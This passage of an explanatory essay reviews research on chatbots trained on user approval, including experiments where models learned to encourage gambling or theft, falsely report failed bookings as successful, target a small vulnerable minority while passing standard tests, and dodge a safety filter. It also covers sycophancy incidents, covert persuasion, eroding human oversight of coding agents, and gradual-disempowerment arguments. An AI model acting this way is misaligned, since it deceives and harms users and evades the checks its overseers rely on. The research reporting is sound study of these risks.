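Outsiders can measure a feed's effects by recruiting users, as Gauthier and colleagues did. To find out what the feed was optimised for, they would need the company's training objective and its records of live trials, including how long each trial ran and which versions lost. X had published source code a few months before the experiment, but a ranker's code does not show why that version beat the alternatives.

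## What chatbots learn from users' approval

A feed's operator has to infer what people like from their clicks, but chatbot users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a company can train the next version of its chatbot on those ratings. Approval then becomes the objective, as a proxy for whether the reply helped. The proxy fails when a user likes a false or harmful reply. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy.

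Developers have traditionally paid people to rate replies according to written guidelines. The model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. Users' ratings are free and come from the people the product is meant for. Users also reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so training on their ratings can teach a model to please different people in different ways.

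### Repeated retraining on ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this kind of training on a small model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Meta had already trained it to avoid harmful replies. Other language models played the users. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot has a batch of conversations with simulated users.
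2. The simulated user rates each reply from 1 to 10. If $p_k$ is the probability of rating $k$, the reply's reward is the average rating, $r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p_k$.
3. The highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. In a batch of 160, that means ten of each.
4. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely.

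The updated chatbot then starts the next round. This is the same improvement loop as the news app's, but with approval instead of reading minutes. Williams and colleagues repeated this until the reward stopped rising, then examined the version with the highest reward, as a company probably would.

They ran the loop in four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
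| Therapy | A user describes a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Say the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, which made the user more likely to try it |
| Politics | A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

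Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit proposed selling medicine from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to hide it. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training.

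The chatbot did not have to change the simulated users' tastes to get good ratings. Williams and colleagues call this *feedback gaming*, because the chatbot exploits flaws in how people already give ratings. The traveller who thinks the flight is booked gives a good rating because they cannot see the error, and the person who wants permission to gamble does so because permission feels good at the time. The chatbot therefore steers individual decisions without needing a long horizon, since the conversations were only one or two replies long. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, training was unstable and harm did not increase much.

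### Targeting the users who reward harm

At first, every simulated user gave ratings that the chatbot could exploit. This was especially unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rate honest advice above encouragement to drink. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the therapy users reward good advice and left a minority who rewarded encouragement. The chatbot could see background notes that described this minority as gullible or overdependent on it. Even when the minority made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

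A made-up example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 8 and good advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and good advice 8. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the average rating is 2.12 when the chatbot encourages everyone, 7.92 when it gives everyone good advice, and 8.00 when it encourages only the vulnerable users and gives everyone else good advice. Targeting raises the average by only 0.08 points, which a company might never notice. But the training method works on individual conversations. Good advice to a vulnerable user gets a 4, among the lowest ratings in the batch, so training makes the chatbot less likely to give that kind of user good advice.

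The chatbot could learn to target vulnerable users without notes about their gullibility. In further tests with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, Williams and colleagues made a favourite colour the only difference in the notes, and the chatbot learned to target users who liked red. When they removed the notes and made the users' first messages hard to tell apart, it struggled in one-reply conversations but succeeded when it had a second turn. Finally, they gave both groups identical opening messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by their responses. It made more mistakes in this test, where 75% of its conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users were harmful.

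Targeting also makes the problem harder for testers to detect. On two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model. General tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour, so an auditor would have to look at conversations like those used in training.

### Remedies that helped and remedies that backfired

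Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those scores could have concluded that it had worked.

The researchers then used another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter missed this even though its input included the failed booking and its instructions were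 to treat hiding errors from the user as deception.

The filter caught most of the open encouragement in the therapy and politics settings, but the chatbot still learned to produce it. The conversations that passed the filter were borderline, and training the chatbot on the ones users liked best was apparently enough to teach it to go further. Such a filter changes which harmful replies earn a reward, but the chatbot is still rewarded for pleasing the user.

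Williams and colleagues also let one trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although the training had never rewarded any particular reasoning. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence about the chatbot's aims. It is better evidence that someone who checks the reasoning for admissions of harm could find kind-sounding excuses instead.

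### How artificial the ratings were

No real person rated anything in these experiments. The booking tool always failed. In the advice setting, users who took the harmful action always had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does.

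Given the 2% result, it matters less whether the average simulated user is realistic. The result requires only that some real users reward harmful replies and that the chatbot can recognise them, and both assumptions are plausible. But the simulated vulnerable users all consistently rewarded the same thing, whereas real ratings are rare and noisy, and companies train on many other signals at once. A pattern among 2% of real users would therefore be harder for a model to learn.

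### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has run a similar loop on its own chatbot, Meta AI. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users give to about one message in a thousand. They chose it partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. From a million past messages, they trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to score well on helpfulness and safety, with a different weight on predicted hearts in each, and tested all three on the public:

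| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The rate of hearts rose 28%, from about 100 per 100,000 messages to 128. Replies became more cheerful, and the biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The "bye" column shows how the proxy failed. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so past messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still talking.

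The heart predictor was poor at telling true replies from false ones and sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request. Both faults are more worrying than repeated goodbyes, which are silly and easy to spot. Meta's separate safety and helpfulness scores had to compensate for the predictor's faults. Han and colleagues broke their results down by type of use, so the results don't show whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently.

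In a more public failure, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

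OpenAI's checks failed for a related reason. Before releasing the update, the company tried it on a small number of users, and their ratings, preferences and usage showed that they liked it. But the trial measured approval too, so it couldn't expose a fault in using approval as an objective. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response.

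OpenAI has since promised to include such tests in its release process and to block a release over behaviour problems even when the user trial looks good. These changes address the selection step, where users' approval had outweighed testers' judgement. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help against flattery that people tire of. But a longer horizon can also reward a system for forming users' habits or changing their tastes, as the models of influence incentives showed, and a user who has become dependent on a chatbot may report being satisfied for a long time. Han and colleagues likewise name retention as a future training target.

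### Potential and actual disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often ordinary conversations with a chatbot put people's judgment at risk. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer chatbot of the AI company Anthropic. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which gave them access to data that outsiders rarely see.

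They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. The term applies to one person in one situation, not to society as a whole losing influence over its institutions. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no more disempowered in this sense.

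Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could lead this person astray in three ways:

| Type | In the forest example | What counts as severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The person comes to believe the forest is degraded scrubland | The chatbot confirms a delusion or provides made-up information |
| Value judgment distortion | The person feels pressed into ranking economic needs above the forest | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the chatbot |
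| Action distortion | The person submits a comment the chatbot wrote, which doesn't express their view | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did next, so the study mainly measures *potential*, whether the conversation could have had one of these effects. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. That control creates potential for disempowerment, but actual disempowerment depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interest. The study counts disempowerment as *actual* only when there is some sign that it occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message the chatbot wrote.

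One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common of the three severe types, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two severe types each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

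The rate depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. Typical cases included a chatbot that confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them, called a partner "toxic", or wrote complete romantic messages and told the user when to send them. In most of these conversations, users had asked for the verdict or the script.

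Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. Some users ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of beliefs the chatbot had endorsed. Others immediately regretted sending messages it had drafted. The researchers think the true rates are higher, because people may not notice the effect or return to mention it. The rates could also be too high, because a user who thanks the chatbot for confirming a conspiracy may have believed in it just as firmly beforehand. Measuring the chatbot's control over such beliefs would require comparing similar users who got different replies, and this study only observed what happened.

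The percentages are also rough. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and rating a moderate case as severe would still count as within one level.

### What users approved of

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three types of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Where there were signs of actual disempowerment, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, while those whose actions or value judgments had gone wrong gave much lower ones. The method partly explains the low ratings, because the researchers identified many of these cases by the user's regret. But the high ratings fit the example of Bob, who approved of conspiracy theories once he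 believed them. A system trained on such ratings would learn to repeat harms that users don't notice, though it would learn to avoid the others.

Knowing about sycophancy may offer limited protection. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a focus-group study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, found that participants who recognised open flattery still felt drawn to it.

The ratings don't prove that users preferred the risky replies, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated different ones. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a *preference model*, which developers train to predict people's judgments and then use as a reward. Theirs had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen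 replies were about as disempowering as the average reply, so this newer training signal neither favoured disempowering replies, as users seemed to, nor selected against them.

Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but a release alone can't explain an increase that took months. A shift towards personal subjects can't explain it either, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot, or more vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings. People may also have rated fewer ordinary answers as models made fewer plain mistakes, so personal conversations would make up more of the sample. Sharma and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, and the rise is not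 evidence that training on approval caused it.

### Open and covert persuasion

Randomised experiments can show whether a chatbot changes minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four such experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinions by about 13 points and beat every group of people:

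| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up.

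In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Most of these effects faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, it had no detectable effect on a new donation.

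In each of these conversations, the AI had a willing listener and a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a company could do by secretly changing a chatbot's instructions. They built their own chatbot service on Claude Sonnet 5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation about the payment that was openly meant to persuade them.

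Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with covert persuasion and by 21 points with the open conversation.

The covert chatbot seldom had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. These missed users explain only part of why covert persuasion had less effect than open persuasion. Covert instructions raised the share of participants who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, which implies an effect of about 0.068 on those the chatbot reached. That is twice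 the overall figure but only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. A passing mention, typically 54 words long, is much weaker than a sustained argument. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more of its arguments but were no more persuaded.

A determined company could probably persuade people more effectively than Velez and colleagues did, since they changed only the instructions, kept them restrained, and tested one policy. A company could also train the model to persuade, though independent auditors could look for one-sided answers. Even a tiny average effect could matter in a close election.

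Users rated even this restrained covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although they used it just as much during the experiment. Training on approval would therefore tend to discourage a chatbot from arguing against its users, and the small covert effect is weak evidence of what happens when a chatbot tells people what they want to hear. The covert chatbot also had to bring up basic income itself, whereas most users in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged had asked for Claude's judgment.

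## How people and institutions hand decisions over

People also hand decisions to software that doesn't flatter them or argue with them, because it is fast and usually right. When a system performs well, its users have less reason to check it, and each check they drop gives the system more control over the outcome. This can happen even if the system's objective rewards only doing the task well and gives it no incentive to influence its users.

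Suppose a company brings in a system to deal with suppliers' invoices, which an accountant used to handle alone. The company could set it up in four ways:

| Arrangement | What the system does | What the accountant does | If the accountant does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends paying or refusing | Decides and makes the payment | Nobody gets paid |
| Approval by default | Prepares each payment | Can stop it | The payment goes out |
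| Delegated action | Pays invoices within set limits | Sets the limits, watches and steps in | Payments within the limits continue |
| Full automation | Pays all invoices and handles exceptions | Sees only monthly totals | Everything continues |

The table shows who acts, but that person may not have control. An accountant who follows every recommendation leaves the decisions to the system, as does the editor who publishes whatever the ranking puts on the front page.

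### Why a better system gets fewer checks

People can have good reasons to stop checking. Let $p$ be the share of invoices the system gets wrong, $q$ the share of those errors that a check catches, $L$ the cost of an error that gets through, and $c$ the cost of a check. Checking an invoice pays only if

$$p\,q\,L > c.$$

Suppose checking an invoice costs £2 and catches half of all errors, and each error costs £200. Checking saves money when the system gets more than 2% of invoices wrong. At an error rate of 2.1%, the accountant should check everything, and 1.05% of payments go wrong. If an update cuts the error rate to 1.9%, she should stop checking, and 1.9% of payments go wrong. The company saves about 30p per invoice, but the number of bad payments nearly doubles. The accountant also stops collecting the evidence that would show her if a later update made the system worse.

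Psychologists use the term *automation bias* when people trust an automated aid more than its accuracy justifies. People may act on the aid's wrong advice, or miss a problem because the aid did not flag it.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how often people adopt wrong answers from a chatbot. Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

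Some participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. The first experiment had 359 participants:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, set to give the right answer | 71.0% |
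| Chatbot available, set to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

The 79.8% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. The change in accuracy is a better measure. A chatbot set to give wrong answers reduced correct answers by 14 percentage points, which implies a fall of about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted it. Accuracy was about 40 points higher with a right chatbot than with a wrong one, and roughly 74 points higher where people consulted it. So when people consulted the chatbot, changing its answer usually changed theirs, which is control in the causal sense.

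Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall measurably among people who happened to receive more of the wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They distinguish it from using a calculator for a defined task. In an account by Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw suggests that it happens partly because AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt" and rarely describes a subject as outside its area. But the experiment recorded participants' answers but not their thoughts, and some may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be rational. Participants who knew chatbots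 to be good at puzzles had no reason to expect one that was wrong half the time.

Another of their experiments tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. Half of the 450 participants got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. They still got only 45.5% of puzzles right when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had to solve a puzzle without it. Because the same participants got both payment and feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

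The effect also persisted under time pressure. With 30 seconds per puzzle, people who used the chatbot at least twice answered 71% of puzzles correctly when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were more likely to resist wrong answers in the first experiment, but not in the one with the time limit.

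Trick puzzles are an unusual task, and the participants had little at stake. In the studies that Xu and Dean cite, judges deciding real cases gave risk scores little weight. But much of the advice people ask chatbots for is harder to check than a puzzle. Relying on AI can also make later checking harder. Endoscopy research by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), cited by Shaw and Nave, found that doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI's recommendations could get worse at diagnosis without it.

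### How people supervise software agents

An agent carrying out a long task asks its user for many more decisions than a chatbot does. The best usage data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The share of GitHub projects that show signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Chatbots still have many more users. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025.

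Hours of use don't show how many decisions people have handed over, since a developer might spend those 20 hours reading every line. An earlier Anthropic study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), measured supervision directly. At the time, Claude Code's default settings required the user to approve each action. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, new users turned off all manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

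These users seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. That could be better supervision, because a person who approves everything may notice less than one who steps in when something looks wrong. But an agent that works longer between messages also gives its user more chances to interrupt. People who found the agent unreliable probably gave up before their 750th session, so the most experienced users are a selected group. Anthropic adds that some people may simply have been changing a default that didn't suit them.

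The longest stretches of uninterrupted work, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users were gradually trusting more in systems that could already do the work.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They found what agents wrote hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the developers' aim as "efficient, not perfect" oversight.

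Relying on tests to check an agent's code is risky when the agent is also working to pass them, because the code can pass without doing its job. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research that found such code in practice.

### When the approval itself becomes automatic

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so this doesn't prove that users were careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and nearly half of the people who used the agent from a command line had written rules that let it run almost anything.

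To find out whether people were reading permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers who knew they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

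An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused only six commands that the check would have allowed, so requiring their approval as well would have added almost no protection, raising the total blocked to 943.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was defending a change to its own product. But the gap is large, and data from real use show a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated approval. Users chose their own approval mode, so part of this difference may come from differences between the two groups of users.

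In August, Anthropic made automated approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Anthropic says teams and businesses that use automated approval ship about 25% more code changes. Users can switch back to manual approval.

For dangerous commands, this looks like useful delegation, since users were deciding badly and the check decides better. It also gives Anthropic more control, because the company builds the check and can change what it allows.

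Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. They know what they want, so they are in a good position to judge whether a plan fits, but to answer a permission request they must judge whether a technical step is safe. A developer who approves plans and leaves the commands to Claude Code may therefore keep more real control than one who clicks "approve" hundreds of times.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

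Each of these choices can make sense to the person who makes it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that enough such choices could permanently deprive humanity of influence over its economy, culture and governments. They argue that this could happen even if no AI sought power and each system did exactly what its operator asked.

Institutions serve people partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more, though it is less visible, that institutions can't run without people. A café sells coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because employers need their work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%.

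Governments also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Culture has a limit too, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

AI could replace human participation in the economy, government and culture. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. If AI can do nearly all mental work, there may be no such tasks left to move to. Wages would then fall, and consumers would lose influence along with their income. A state that taxes AI companies depends less on its citizens, and one with automated police has fewer people who might refuse orders. Ideologies that harm people could spread through AI systems even with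 few healthy human followers.

People and institutions that keep humans in important roles to avoid handing decisions to algorithms are at a competitive disadvantage. A company that insists on human review works more slowly than its rivals, and a government that keeps human planners and soldiers may fall behind other states. Workers also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and more reason to automate.

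How quickly competition shifts decisions to algorithms depends on how much delegation helps firms. Suppose firms that delegate start with a tenth of a market and grow 10% a year, while the others grow 7%. If no firm changes its approach, the delegating firms need about 160 years to reach nine-tenths of the market. If they grow 25% a year and the others 5%, they need about 25 years. Firms also copy successful rivals, which would speed up the shift, while a tax on automated work could cancel a small advantage. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect competitive pressure to delegate, but they don't estimate its strength.

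The economy, culture and government can weaken one another. If AI destroys wages, a government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes, so solving the economic problem makes the political one worse. Companies that profit from automation can also lobby and advertise to protect it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now but have little say over where society is going. In *absolute* disempowerment, people may be unable to secure food, land or energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

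The claim about dependence is plausible and is the most original part of the argument. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so established courts, parties and habits must also help keep a government responsive, along with its need for citizens' taxes. It is unclear how long they would last if the need for people disappeared everywhere at once.

### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for leaving out how societies react. It argues that in these scenarios every feedback loop makes the danger worse and people mostly watch.

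Jedlička describes several mechanisms that could slow, redirect or reverse the process. People act on what they believe about a technology, so a widely believed warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. Workers who lose income or status may organise, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machines in 1811–12. People who feel that a system limits their freedom may resist it even if it helps them, although others may grow attached to AI companions and defend them. Laws and politics also differ between countries. The European Union has stronger labour protections and stricter AI laws than the United States, and China's government tightly controls companies and public debate. Jedlička therefore expects several diverging paths, some with serious conflict, rather than one smooth decline.

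This is a fair objection to any forecast that treats resistance as negligible. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether institutions could correct one another. They argue that some corrections would backfire, but say that people can still intervene. They disagree with Jedlička about whether resistance would be strong enough.

The historical examples don't settle this because, as Jedlička acknowledges, the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. A strike also works only while the employer needs the strikers. Hollywood's writers won limits on AI use after their 2023 strike, when studios still needed them. Resistance may therefore be most effective early, when the harm is still hard to see. Differences between countries could give people time, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that hold back may lose ground to those that don't. Jedlička offers no probabilities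 and allows that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts it.

### Owners, law and the benefits of delegation

Another objection is that people will own the AI systems and collect the profits. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, argues that if AIs earn no wages, the income from their work goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them. Consumers with money would still decide which culture sells, and the leaders of a few governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to avoid losing power. The notes therefore predict an extreme concentration of power among some people rather than the disempowerment of everyone.

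When the interviewer Rob Wiblin raised the ownership objection with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, Duvenaud agreed that such protections were worth trying to set up. But ownership may be less secure than it looks. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrialists during the industrial revolution despite its wealth. Owners would also depend on the state, whose loyalty is in doubt, to enforce their property rights.

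Legal authority can outlast real power too. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. That example also supports the sceptics, because people noticed when English kings lost their power. Parliament fought a civil war against one king and executed him, and another lost his throne in 1688.

Most people would still be disempowered if power were concentrated in a few owners who kept control of the systems. The remedy, however, depends on whether owners have that control. The problem is mainly one of law and politics if they direct the systems, but changing the owners won't help if nobody can direct them.

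Handing over decisions may not be bad, according to the notes. People are often selfish and badly informed, and a competent system that truly served them could give them more of what they want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Similarly, an airline passenger chooses the destination without flying the plane, and has more destinations to choose from than someone who walks.

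This is a strong objection to treating all delegation as a loss, but it assumes that the system serves the person who delegates. A company's AI may serve the company while working against its customers, just as a feed can serve its operator's objective at its readers' expense. Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions could drift away from people's interests even while each system follows its instructions.

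The notes end with a version of the scenario that their author found more convincing than expected. About twenty AI companies compete in several rival parts of the world. Their systems partly pursue worthless goals of their own but still give users an advantage over other people, so people start using them and then adopt beliefs that justify doing so. People who refuse become a shrinking minority. This version requires AI that is moderately unfaithful to its users but doesn't seek power. The author doubts that AI would stay this way, because millions of AI systems would be working on making it more faithful. The author guesses that a scenario in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

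If people hand decisions over gradually, they may be able to deal with problems as they appear, perhaps with AI's help. But small losses of control may escape detection until people have already given up their authority, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Whether it is safe to wait for problems to appear therefore depends partly on what people are measuring.

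### Telling useful delegation from loss of control

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the amount these systems spend without supervision, and the share of popular culture they produce. These figures would measure how much people have delegated, but a high number could mean either that the systems serve people well or that people have lost control. Kulveit and colleagues say that how to distinguish these cases is an open research question.

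One approach is to measure the person's control as well as the system's. Write $y(s, g)$ for the decision that results when the system is $s$ and the person's goal is $g$, and let $d$ measure the difference between two decisions. Then

$$C_{\text{system}} = E\big[d\big(y(s,g),\, y(s',g)\big)\big], \qquad C_{\text{person}} = E\big[d\big(y(s,g),\, y(s,g')\big)\big],$$

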